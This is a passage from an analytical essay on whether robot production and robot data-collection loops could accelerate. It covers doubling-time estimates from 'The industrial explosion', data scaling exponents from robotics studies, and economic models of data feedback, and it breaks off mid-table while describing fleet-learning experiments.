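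*The industrial explosion* also forecasts slower physical growth at the start. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. A reader commented on a web version of the paper that the chip data since 2008 looks more like a doubling every four or five years. The reply accepted this, so the comparison now rests mostly on algorithms.

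The claim that software can be copied faster than robots is harder to dispute. A company that has trained a model can run millions of copies at once, but a company that had designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them. One commenter replied that the hardware is sometimes ready first, since a good enough driving model could take over cars that Tesla has already sold. That could automate some industries sooner, though the cars couldn't build more cars.

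Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they work. They estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs might double the workforce. The combined gain is roughly tenfold, but it happens only once, because people can only work so efficiently. The estimate may also be too high, since a commenter noted that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions would add little there.

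Robots then replace the human workers, closing the production loop. A large set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the set as a whole would reproduce, though no single robot would copy itself. Much later, very small machines might build things on an atomic scale, which would be faster because small things take less time to build. This nanotechnology stage is the most speculative of the three, and the case for the production loop doesn't depend on it.

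In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement might be stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that copying a working factory takes no new ideas, while AI that improves AI has to keep finding them.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

How long would the first doubling take? Davidson and Hadshar assume today's machines, plus cheap AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies. They then estimate the doubling time in two ways, each time dividing what the equipment costs by what it earns in a year. (The paper's summary table prints both fractions upside down, but the calculations have them the right way up.)

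The estimate they trust more starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, meaning the value of its output minus the materials and services it bought. (The paper prints "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, which doesn't change the ratio.) If all that added value were new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years.

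The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that runs day and night can work three times as many hours, and the paper assumes that good direction makes it twice as productive, so it would earn $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make. At $100,000, a robot would pay for itself in five months.

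Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. Today's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, because the maker can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. In a loop that doubles every year, the maker has to recover the cost of new factories within the year. Builders would also have to put up each factory in weeks, which normally takes one to two years.

| | Factories that build factories | A robot that pays for itself |
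|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | $5.4 trillion | $100,000 |
| Yearly earnings | $2.6 trillion | $240,000 |
| Doubling time before corrections | 25 months | 5 months |
| Main correction upwards | Complex factories take over a year to build | New factories, built in a hurry: 1–2 years |
| Main correction downwards | AI management: 2 to 4 times faster | No pay for human planners and engineers: up to 2 times faster |
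| Result | About a year or less | About a year or less |

The agreement in the bottom row depends on some very rough adjustments, without which the two figures differ by a factor of five. Davidson and Hadshar also give two different answers, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix, where they mention that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

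Both estimates also assume that the robots' entire output goes into making more robots and factories. According to one reply to *The industrial explosion*, people today reinvest only about 20% of what the economy produces and consume the rest. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

### How the growth could accelerate

With fixed technology, robots that build robots multiply at a constant percentage rate, which isn't yet runaway growth. The rate rises only if robots become easier to make. For this, Davidson and Hadshar rely on experience curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry produces more. If the cost of a robot halves, the same effort makes twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

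One estimate of how robot costs fall as production grows relies on other industries, because no trustworthy data for robots were found. Halving costs took 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for hardware, about three for the economy as a whole, and as many as ten for some chemicals. The estimate for robots is one to five doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar discuss data from robots mainly in a footnote to these figures. One of the curves measures research spending instead of units made. To apply it to robots, they assume that research doubles whenever the number of robots does, because there are twice as many opportunities to gather data from the robots and run experiments on them. Data is one of several things that might make robots cheaper or better, and it grows only because the number of robots does.

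The acceleration is easy to work out for an idealized case. Let N be the number of robots as a multiple of the starting number, T the doubling time at the starting growth rate, and k the number of doublings after which the growth rate itself has doubled. Then

dN/dt = (ln 2 / T) × N^(1 + 1/k)

Each set of k doublings takes half as long as the set before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The equation diverges, meaning that N becomes infinite, after kT/ln 2. With T at one year:

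| Doublings before the growth rate doubles (k) | Years until there are 1,000 times as many robots | Doubling time by then | Years until the equation diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 9 hours | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 5 weeks | 4.3 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3 months | 7.2 |
| Growth rate stays constant | 10.0 | 1 year | Never |

If the starting doubling time were three years, every time in the table would be three times as long. If k were ten, as for the slowest industries in the paper, the equation would take 14 years to diverge even with a starting doubling time of one year.

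Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the growth has to slow before the date in the last column. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest plausible doubling time. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A commenter asked why evolution should have found the best possible speed, and the respondent agreed that the true limit could be higher or lower.

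Energy sets another limit. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each ran on the 100 watts of a human body, there could be about 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids made by the time the paper appeared, or about 30 doublings. In the fastest case, the equation predicts that the number of robots would by then be doubling in less than a second, which suggests that the experience curve would fail long before robots reached that limit.

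The curve might also fail because the equation treats everything in the loop as becoming cheaper at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some factories, machines or infrastructure may become cheaper more slowly than robots do, and these would hold back the rest.

### Mines, energy and parts

The time it takes to open mines could limit how fast robots multiply. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* cites industry averages of over a decade from exploration to a finding that a mine is feasible, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years to build the mine and start production. The person who replied questions how much of this is bureaucracy and how much faster the work could go with robots working around the clock and ten times the money. They also point out that robots could still double every year despite a three-year wait for each mine, if each three-year round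 of construction opened eight times as many mines as the last.

This is correct, but work on those mines has to start when there are only an eighth as many robots to dig them. If robots doubled every six months, a three-year wait would mean starting enough mines for 64 times the current number of robots. If they doubled every three months, it would be about 4,000 times. Long construction times therefore do little to stop the first few doublings, but they could easily stop the acceleration unless mines also become much quicker to build.

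Another reader objected that however cheap labour became, energy and raw materials would become expensive as soon as the robots needed a lot of them. The reply was that the estimate based on manufacturing already allows for this, since some of the value that capital produces can be newly mined material. But the estimate's ratio of $5.4 trillion to $2.6 trillion covers manufacturing alone, and leaves out the cost of the mines and power stations that supply it, which would also have to double.

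Davidson and Hadshar's better argument is that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found new deposits, used less or switched to something else. A commenter argued that the world economy has grown by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 in the past 10,000 years, so it would be surprising if shortages stopped the next tenfold growth. The commenter put the chance of a bottleneck during the next thousandfold growth below half, but would not find one particularly surprising. The first row of the table reaches thousandfold growth in under a year and a half.

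Energy could limit growth from the beginning. A solar panel takes one to four years to produce as much energy as its manufacture used, according to research another commenter cites, and a wind turbine in Brazil took about half a year. A factory system that ran only on its own solar panels could not double in less time than its panels take to do this. Other readers answered that this limit applies only to current panels, since duckweed, a water plant, doubles in days on sunlight alone. But the estimate of one year for the first doubling assumes current technology, so current figures apply to it. The first robots could avoid the problem by drawing on existing power stations, though only while they were a small part of the economy.

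One commenter independently estimated the doubling time from physics. Making a kilogram of industrial equipment takes around 100 megajoules, and such equipment runs at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. Dividing the energy by the power gives a doubling time of four months to three years, if no machine ever stands idle. A first doubling within about a year is therefore not physically absurd, but towards the fast end of the range.

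Robots also can't yet make most of their own parts. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) mentions a factory opened by the Chinese company UBTech where humanoid robots assemble other humanoids, but assembly is only the last step. The Bulgarian news site Taralej reports in *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026) that Elon Musk has said nearly all the components of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, are new and have no existing supply chain.

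Even a small share of human work can limit how much robot production speeds up. If robots did 90% of the work of building a robot instantly and for free, but people still did the other 10% at the old pace, output could rise at most tenfold. A commenter made this objection by citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gains from speeding up part of a task. The production loop can compound without being limited by human labour only when robots do practically everything, which is why Davidson and Hadshar begin their estimates at that point.

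### How fast robots are multiplying now

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. When Davidson and Hadshar wrote, the most recent doubling had taken six years, so growth shows no sign of accelerating yet. The federation expects yearly installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, or by 7 to 8% a year.

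The stock of robots grows by less than the number installed each year because old robots drop out. Rzeczpospolita gives 603,000 new robots for 2025. The stock grew 9% to 5.08 million, so roughly 180,000 robots must have left service, and about three in ten new robots only replaced old ones. A self-building fleet would also have to replace its old robots, which the idealized equation leaves out.

These are mostly ordinary industrial robots that people still have to build and install, so their slow growth doesn't refute the production loop. But the first doubling would have to come about eight times as fast as it would at the current rate.

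Sales of humanoid robots are growing faster, but from a tiny base. The federation's first count found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026). Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If the forecast is right, yearly shipments will double about every 13 months over that period, which is close to the pace Davidson and Hadshar estimate for robots that build more robots.

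The resemblance is misleading, because people will build most of these robots, in factories and with suppliers that would otherwise make something else. Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to switch to making robots, which can produce very rapid growth for several years. This growth doesn't require a production loop, and it ends when no suitable factories are left to convert.

### More robots, more data

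A fleet's total data can't grow faster than the fleet for long unless each robot records more. Suppose every robot records the same number of hours each year. A fleet of fixed size doubles its data in the second year but adds only a tenth to it in the eleventh. If the fleet grows by 9% a year, the growth of its data gradually falls to 9% as well. If the fleet doubles every year, the data eventually does too. Moving from one eight-hour shift to round-the-clock work would triple the hours from each robot, but only once.

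By adding robots, the production loop could therefore keep the deployment data loop supplied long after a fixed fleet had little to add. Paxton hopes this growth in numbers will one day make up for how little each deployment teaches. However, Paxton's objection about variety applies to robot factories at least as much as to other workplaces, since a million robots fitting the same joint would record nearly the same data.

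Robots building robots also depends on data. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates start with robots that can already do any physical job as well as a person, and developers need data, from deployment or elsewhere, to give robots that skill. Today's robots are a long way from having it. Most uses of humanoids are still specialized and often require teleoperation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). A federation official told reporters, according to The Straits Times, that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work because research institutions and companies had bought them, in some cases to generate training data. For now, then, the shortage of data is a greater obstacle to robots building robots than any shortage of robots is to collecting data.

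AI-assisted research could change this by increasing what a policy learns from each hour of recordings, for example through better training methods or choices of what to record. In the discussion of *The industrial explosion*, one reply supposes that superintelligent AI would learn ten times as much as people do from each experiment and each robot built, but that after this single jump costs would fall along the same curve as before. A commenter thought the curve itself might become steeper, since modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt where earlier builders might have needed a thousand, and the reply allowed that this was possible. If a policy learned ten times as much from each hour, that would be like having ten times as many robots. Reaching that number would take about 27 years if the number of robots grew 9% a year, but little more than three if it doubled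 every year. Better research methods would therefore help most while robots are still multiplying slowly.

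## The returns to data a runaway loop would need

Levine expects better policies to put more robots to work, where they gather more data, while Paxton expects better policies to leave fewer mistakes to learn from. Both effects can occur at once, so the deployment data loop accelerates only if the first outweighs the second by enough to overcome the diminishing returns to data. A simple model leaves out too much to forecast whether this will happen, but it gives a threshold to compare with measurements.

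### Three exponents and a threshold

Let e be the share of attempts that fail, and D the useful data that the fleet has gathered so far. In many areas of machine learning, errors fall roughly as a power of the data:

e = A × D^(−a)

The scaling exponent a determines how much data each improvement requires. At 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times the data, and at 0.25 it takes 16 times.

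More reliable robots find more customers, so the fleet size N rises as failures fall:

N = B × e^(−b)

If b is 1, halving the failure rate doubles the fleet. If b is 2, it quadruples the fleet.

The useful data that one robot records in a year is proportional to e^g. If g is 0, a reliable robot's recordings are as useful for training as an unreliable robot's. If g is 1, useful data per robot falls in proportion to the failure rate e. This is roughly Paxton's case, because informative failures become rare. A and B are constants that only set the scale.

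The whole fleet therefore gathers useful data at a rate proportional to N × e^g. Substituting the first two equations gives

dD/dt ∝ D^(a(b − g))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If a(b − g) is below 1, the data keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. At exactly 1, the percentage stays the same. Above 1, it rises, which is runaway growth, and the equation diverges at a finite date.

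Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/a) times as much data, and the fleet then gathers useful data 2^(b − g) times as fast. The next halving comes sooner only if this speedup is larger than the increase in data needed. Runaway growth therefore requires b − g to be greater than 1/a, which is 2 when a is 0.5.

The table shows how long each halving takes when a is 0.5 and the first halving takes a year.

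| b | g | How data grows | First halving | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | In proportion to time | 1 year | 4 years | 16 years | 64 years |
| 1 | 0 | As time squared | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 0 | Exponentially | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 | 0 | Runaway | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

In the second row, the loop works as its supporters describe, but the first four halvings take 15 years and the fifth would take another 16. In the bottom row, all the halvings after the first happen within a single year.

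Xiaomi's nut-installing robot illustrates how high the threshold is. Its failure rate fell by a factor of 4.9 in four months. If a is 0.5, an improvement of that size would have to increase the number of robots at work more than 24-fold for the loop to accelerate. If useful data per robot also fell in proportion to the failure rate, the number of robots would have to grow about 118-fold.

A one-time improvement in training methods would make the loop faster without bringing it closer to the threshold. If a policy learned ten times as much from every recording, each future halving would take a tenth of the time, but the ratio between the times for successive halvings would stay the same. Runaway growth would require research that raised *a* or kept producing better methods as the fleet grew.

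### Factories, floors and full markets

The model assumes that a company can supply every robot its customers want. If factories can't keep up with demand, production determines the size of the fleet. Suppose the fleet's useful data doubles every year because the number of robots does. If a is 0.5, failures then halve every two years. This steady exponential improvement comes from the factories rather than from the loop. If g is 1, the same fleet's useful data doubles only every 18 months, and failures halve every three years. If data grew by only 9% a year, like the world's stock of industrial robots, failures would halve about every 16 years, even if every recording stayed as useful as before.

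Some failures will remain however much data a policy has. A camera can't see behind a box, and a worn gripper sometimes slips. The first equation then needs a floor, E:

e = E + A × D^(−a)

Suppose that the floor is 0.1% and the robots start with a failure rate of 10%. With 10,000 times the original data, the failure rate is about 0.2%, and more data can remove only the half that is above the floor. Further gains in reliability therefore soon become too small to attract new customers, whatever the value of b. The fleet stops growing, data arrives at a constant rate, and the percentage growth of the total dataset falls towards zero. Before that point, the fleet could still grow enormously. With b at 3, a hundredfold fall in the failure rate would support a million times as many robots.

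Studies of precise work provide some evidence of such a limit. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph describes a 2026 simulation study by Xu and colleagues that counted the demonstrations a policy needed to reach a fixed success rate at different tolerances. The logarithm of that number rose in proportion to 1/(P − c), where P is the permitted error, measured as a length, and c is the system's limit. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations needed grows without bound.

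To see how abruptly this can happen, suppose that the limit is half a millimetre, and that a policy needs 100 demonstrations to work within 1.5 millimetres and 1,000 to work within one. By the same formula, it would need 100,000 for 0.75 millimetres and 100 billion for 0.6. Xu and colleagues found that adding a wrist camera or using a better expert lowered the limit. Engineers can therefore lower it by changing the robot or its teacher, but not by collecting more of the same data.

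A full market ends acceleration even without a floor. Once every customer who wants a robot has one, better reliability no longer enlarges the fleet, so b is effectively zero. If a is 0.5, each halving of the failure rate then takes four times as long as the one before, or eight times as long if g is 1. Runaway growth could therefore only be temporary. It might be short, or it might transform the industry before it ended.

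### How economists model the feedback

Economists have studied similar loops in companies that learn from their customers. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) consider firms that must guess the best way to make their product. The best technique keeps changing, and each sale provides a clue to it. A firm that guesses better makes better goods, which encourages it to produce more, and the extra sales provide more clues.

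They measure a firm's knowledge by the precision of its forecast, which is one divided by the expected squared error. Each independent clue adds the same amount to this precision, so if old clues kept their value, the typical error would fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of clues, a scaling exponent of 0.5. This exponent is only an analogy for robots, since forecasting one moving quantity is much simpler than controlling a robot arm.

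A new firm that enters a market of data-rich rivals can grow along an S-shaped curve. At first, each gain in knowledge makes the next one larger, provided that (among other conditions) goods sell for a high enough price and the firm can expand its use of data cheaply. Later, returns diminish. A firm can also get stuck in the early stage, because with little data it makes poor goods, has little reason to produce many of them, and so collects little new data. It may have to sell at a loss to escape. This resembles Levine's concern with getting the loop started, and it gives a robotics company a reason to accept unprofitable early customers.

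In a simulation where every firm starts with little data and they all grow together, knowledge and output show diminishing returns from the start. The accelerating stage occurs when a latecomer is catching up with established rivals. Every robotics company today is short of data, so the field looks more like the simulation than like a latecomer catching up. One company's rapid early growth would therefore be weak evidence that the whole field is accelerating.

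Farboodi and Veldkamp find that data used solely to improve predictions can sustain long-run growth only if perfect forecasts would make infinite output possible and nothing that affects production is truly random. They consider both conditions implausible. A society that knew tomorrow's conditions perfectly could at most produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is a finite amount. Similarly, a packing robot with a perfect policy could still pack only so many boxes an hour.

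The exception is data used for research and development. Each improvement then adds to the quality the firm has already reached, instead of bringing it closer to a fixed best technique. If improvements multiply quality instead of adding to it, growth could stay exponential. A robotics firm would need to use its recordings to design better hands or invent new kinds of work, as well as to reduce mistakes in existing jobs. Even so, Farboodi and Veldkamp describe exponential growth, and runaway growth would need stronger feedback.

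Their model also lets data lose value as conditions change. The more a firm knows, the larger the share of its knowledge it loses in each period. The robot model can include a simpler version of this, in which a fixed share of useful data expires each year. If a(b − g) is below 1, the stock of useful data levels off when new recordings only replace expired ones. If it is above 1, a fleet needs a minimum stock of data to grow. A fleet that starts below the minimum loses useful data faster than it gathers more, while one that starts above it accumulates useful data at an accelerating rate. How much this matters depends on the job. A warehouse's products change every season, but a robot's data on friction should stay useful for as long as its gripper is in use.

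*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) studies competition between firms. In its main model, two firms set prices and compete for a fixed number of customers in each period. The winner serves all the customers and learns from them, which makes its product more valuable in the next period. Learning eventually reaches a maximum, but Hagiu and Wright show that their results also hold for most learning curves without one.

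The number of customers in this model is fixed, so data never arrives faster. In the robot model's terms, b is zero, so the assumptions rule out runaway growth. Yet once a firm wins one period, its advantage grows and it wins every later period. A robotics company could likewise pull further ahead of its rivals, as Pathak expects, while its robots improved more and more slowly.

A firm with less data can still overtake one with more. Suppose customers value the established firm's accumulated learning at 10 and it can learn nothing more. A newcomer's data is worth nothing for five periods and 12 from then on, and the products are otherwise equal. By Hagiu and Wright's formula, the newcomer wins from the start if the firms discount profits by less than about 3.6% per period. It can afford to subsidize its first customers because its product will eventually be better. A better learning method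 could therefore be worth more than a head start. In a later article on policy, Hagiu and Wright add that data usually locks customers in less than ordinary network effects, which make a product more useful because other people use it.

### The exponent for new places

For robots, researchers have to measure the shape of the learning curve, which economists can assume. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) provided an early and unusually careful measurement. People used handheld grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations, and the researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad, facing forwards.

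Researchers trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of a place and an object, then tested them with objects and places not in the training data. Testers awarded points for each step of the task. The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of combinations.

The forecast for the mouse task gives a rough value for the exponent. The policy scored 0.933 out of 1 with 32 combinations, and the fitted curve predicts a score of 0.99 with 1,191. The gap to a perfect score would shrink by a factor of 6.7 with 37 times as many combinations, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. On the same curve, a score of 0.999 would take about 95,000 combinations.

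Both forecasts are uncertain. Lin and colleagues fitted the curve to only six points, and they left out a floor because that was too few to justify another parameter. The mouse scores also varied across the eight test environments, with a standard deviation of 0.088, which is larger than the remaining gap of 0.067.

Performance followed no clear power law as the researchers added demonstrations in the same places. In the largest experiment, with 16 places and 64 objects, it levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although they had collected more than 6,400. They recommend about 50 demonstrations for each combination of place and object in tasks of similar difficulty. A robot that made one attempt a minute would reach 50 in under an hour, and after that its recordings would do little to help a policy trained this way work elsewhere. More recordings could still make the policy more reliable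 at the original station, but the study did not test this.

This changes how one should count D and N in the model. If progress is measured by performance in new places, the loop depends on how many new places better policies allow robots to work in, and extra sales to an existing site add little. This also helps explain why four people could collect enough data in an afternoon for policies that succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. The four people kept moving to new surroundings, which a robot at work seldom does.

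Training on a wider variety of robot bodies may bring similar benefits. Ai and colleagues, in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, trained a walking policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and six-legged robots. The more bodies they included, the better the policy controlled unfamiliar ones. According to the Shanghai monograph, adding bodies helped substantially more than adding data from the same bodies. A company whose robots are all identical gets none of this variety from its fleet.

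### Half a million hours

The startup Generalist has studied far larger datasets. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The company pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of this data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next action followed the formula

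L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

where Dc is a constant and α plays the same part as a. The post gives no value for α in its text, so the result establishes the shape of the curve but not its place in the threshold.

The formula sets no lower limit on prediction error, and a policy that predicts recorded actions slightly worse can still complete more tasks. Shanghai AI Laboratory mentions an earlier study in which the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse than the one with the highest success rate. Generalist also tested real robots in blind comparisons and found that more pretraining data raised their success rates. These results are better evidence that the data was useful, but Generalist fitted its power law only to the prediction errors.

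Generalist announced the next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, when the dataset had grown to more than 500,000 hours. The company compared success rates on three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. On average, a model without pretraining succeeded 19% of the time and GEN-0 succeeded 64% of the time. GEN-1 reached 99% with about an hour of robot data for each task.

Failures fell from 36% to 1% while the dataset slightly less than doubled, but Generalist also used more computation, new training methods, reinforcement learning and better techniques for running the model. Attributing the whole improvement to data would give an exponent of nearly 6, and the loop could then run away with b − g as low as 0.17. Research and engineering can therefore make a company look as if it has passed the threshold even when the returns to data are ordinary.

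The pretraining data did not come from a deployment loop either. Generalist writes that the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 were trained on data from people wearing inexpensive recording devices, without any robot data. The company can send those devices wherever it expects to find something new, while a working fleet goes where customers need it. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than its volume. The exponent for fleet recordings could therefore be lower, although they have the advantage of showing the robot's own mistakes.

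The company's next model, GEN-1.5, was released in August (Harvey, 2026, *Watch Once, Learn Fast*). It succeeded at simple new tasks 59% of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters, according to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. After brief training on about 50 demonstrations of each task, it succeeded 83% of the time. Failures thus fell by a factor of 2.4 for 50 times as many examples, which would imply an exponent of only about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the model learned in two different ways, but it suggests that pretraining can greatly reduce the data needed for a first success, while reliability still requires much more.

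The Toyota Research Institute's 2026 study of policies trained on many tasks supports a similar conclusion. The Shanghai monograph reports that a pretrained policy needed only a third to a fifth as much data for a new task as a policy trained on that task alone. Without training on the new task, the pretrained policy had mixed results. Needing less data speeds up the model's loop, as a better training method would, but doesn't by itself raise the exponent.

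### Larger models and more computation

More data may help only if the model grows too. In Generalist's experiments with GEN-0, models with one billion parameters stopped improving as pretraining continued, while models with seven billion kept improving. A company that saw only the smaller model's results might wrongly conclude that more data would not help.

In a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues, the robotaxi company Waymo trained models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users would move and to plan a route among them. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory, the prediction error fell as a power of the computation used in training. Driving performance also improved in tests where the model's own choices affected what happened next, which is more convincing evidence than prediction error alone. But the threshold depends on the return to data, so a power law in computation can't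 be used in it directly.

The best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset in percentage terms, so with ten times as much data, the best model would be about 32 times as large. Training computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by data, so it would grow about 300-fold. If robots follow a similar rule, a runaway loop would need its computing power to grow much faster than its data. The cost of computation could then end the acceleration well before the market was full.

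The exponent is likely to differ between settings. Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, found power laws both for policies that imitate recorded behaviour and for models that predict what will happen next, but the coefficients depended heavily on the task, the model's design and how its inputs were split into tokens. A meta-analysis of 327 papers by Sartor and Thompson (2025), which the Shanghai monograph cites, found that robot performance generally follows power laws and improves faster than performance on language tasks. Its average covers such different tasks and measures that it is of little use for predicting how any particular fleet will improve.

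Counting raw data can also distort the curve. In one simulated benchmark described in the monograph, a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations matched the best existing results because the researchers had selected the most helpful ones. If a company adds three times as many recordings and most are redundant, the measured exponent will be low. Better selection would raise the exponent even if the robots did the same work.

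### Applying the threshold

Only the experiment with new places and objects provides an exponent that fits the threshold reasonably well:

| Study | Data | Measure | Exponent for data | Runaway growth needs b − g above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, new places and objects | 1 to 32 combinations | Task score in new places | About 0.5 | About 2 |
| Lin and colleagues, more demonstrations in the same places | 64 to 6,400 demonstrations | Task score in new places | Near 0 after about 800 | No realistic value |
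| Generalist, GEN-0 | Up to 270,000 hours | Prediction error | Power law, value not stated | 1/α, if failures follow prediction error |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours | Task success | None, because methods also changed | Unknown |
| Waymo | 500,000 hours of driving | Prediction error and driving performance | Power law in computation instead | Unknown |

The uncertainty in the first row greatly affects how large b − g would have to be. It would have to exceed 3.3 if the true exponent were 0.3, but only 1.4 if it were 0.7. Even the lower figure requires a strong response from customers, because each halving of the failure rate would have to increase the fleet's yearly supply of useful data more than 2.6-fold.

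Nobody has measured b well. Measuring it would require a company to record how many robots its customers wanted before and after a policy improved, with the price unchanged and enough robots available. Sales figures alone can't separate the effect of reliability from the effects of falling prices, advertising or enthusiasm for robots. If variety matters most, the company should also count new kinds of workplace.

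The value of b probably changes as robots improve. A customer who requires a success rate of 98% won't buy more robots when the rate rises from 80% to 90%. Suppose demand grows tenfold when the rate rises from 96% to 98%, but by only 50% when it rises from 98% to 99%. Each step halves the failure rate, but b is 3.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With a at 0.5 and g at 1, the threshold for b is 3, so the loop would accelerate during the first step and slow down during the second. Short bursts like this, as robots become good enough for one market after another, seem more plausible than a b that stays high through many halvings of the failure rate.

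The evidence on g is no better. g may be close to 1 for human corrections and lower for reinforcement learning, which also learns from successful attempts. It could be negative if, as the policy improved, the robots moved on to jobs from which it learned more per hour. With g at −1 and a at 0.5, any b above 1 would produce runaway growth. This is the most favourable case for Levine's argument, but the failure rate would be harder to interpret because the robots would no longer be doing the same work.

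A company could measure g by saving equal amounts of data from several successive versions of its policy, adding each batch separately to the same starting model, and comparing the improvements on a fixed test. Shanghai AI Laboratory points out that most published curves instead plot performance against demonstrations, hours or similar counts. Few compare a robot's performance with all the real-world interaction, simulation and human work behind it.

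## Whether fleets can improve from their own work

The threshold for runaway growth assumes that recordings from working robots improve the policy at all. Since late 2025, several teams have tested this assumption by running the whole loop on real robots, and all of them ended up with markedly more reliable robots. But people did much of the work needed for these gains, and the experiments differ mainly in which parts of that human work they could do without.

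### Scoring every moment of an attempt

When a robot fails after ten minutes on a job, an operator can mark the attempt as a failure, but that one label covers about 30,000 commands to the arms, most of which were probably fine. To work out which movements helped, Physical Intelligence's Recap method uses a value function, a model that predicts how many steps remain.

Amin and colleagues trained the value function to predict an attempt's remaining score from the camera images and the instruction. They scored recorded attempts by subtracting one point for each step and a large penalty for failure. At any moment in a successful attempt, the remaining score is therefore minus the number of steps left. They scaled the scores to lie between −1 and 0 for every task so that one value function could learn from both short and long tasks.

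The advantage of a stretch of movement compares two of these predictions:

A = r + V(after) − V(before)

where V is the predicted score and r is the score for the steps in between. Suppose that the value function first predicts 400 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 330. The robot has used 50 steps to get 70 steps closer, so the advantage (before scaling) is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20. If the second prediction had been 380, the advantage would have been −30.

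Training adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input at that moment if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that experts' corrections are good.

Keeping the poor movements in the training data seems to help. On the same laundry data, Amin and colleagues tried a common alternative that gives poor movements little or no weight, and the resulting policy had a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly. Only the dataset carries over between rounds of Recap, because after each round they went back to the original pretrained model and trained it on all the data so far. They found that this helped to avoid drift.

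For making espresso and folding mixed laundry, training on the robots' own data more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One policy made espresso for 13 hours straight. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding mixed laundry, which the researchers tested with button-up shirts because they are among the hardest items to fold.

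A smaller experiment tested what robots can learn without corrections. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. So a policy can unlearn a particular mistake from its own attempts, but removing this one fault with one shirt took 1,200 attempts.

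### Training while the robots work

Recap collects a batch of data, retrains the policy and starts again. *SOP* (2026) describes a system that collects data and trains at the same time, with a whole fleet sharing one policy. The paper tests the system with HG-DAgger and with Recap on folding cloth, assembling boxes and restocking groceries. It reports large improvements within hours, and performance that rose almost linearly with the number of robots. That near-linear rise can hold only over a limited range, since a success rate can't go above 100%.

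*Learning While Deploying* builds on this system. Sixteen two-armed robots did eight jobs with a single policy. Four were grocery restocking jobs, and the other four (brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes) usually took three to five minutes each. The fleet worked for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, and people took over when a robot needed correcting.

When the fleet started, the researchers already had 652.5 hours of recordings, including 337 hours of demonstrations and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. Only 128 hours came from robots running earlier policies. The researchers trained first on the stored recordings, then on a mixture of stored and new data.

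| Training | Grocery restocking | Longer jobs | All eight jobs |
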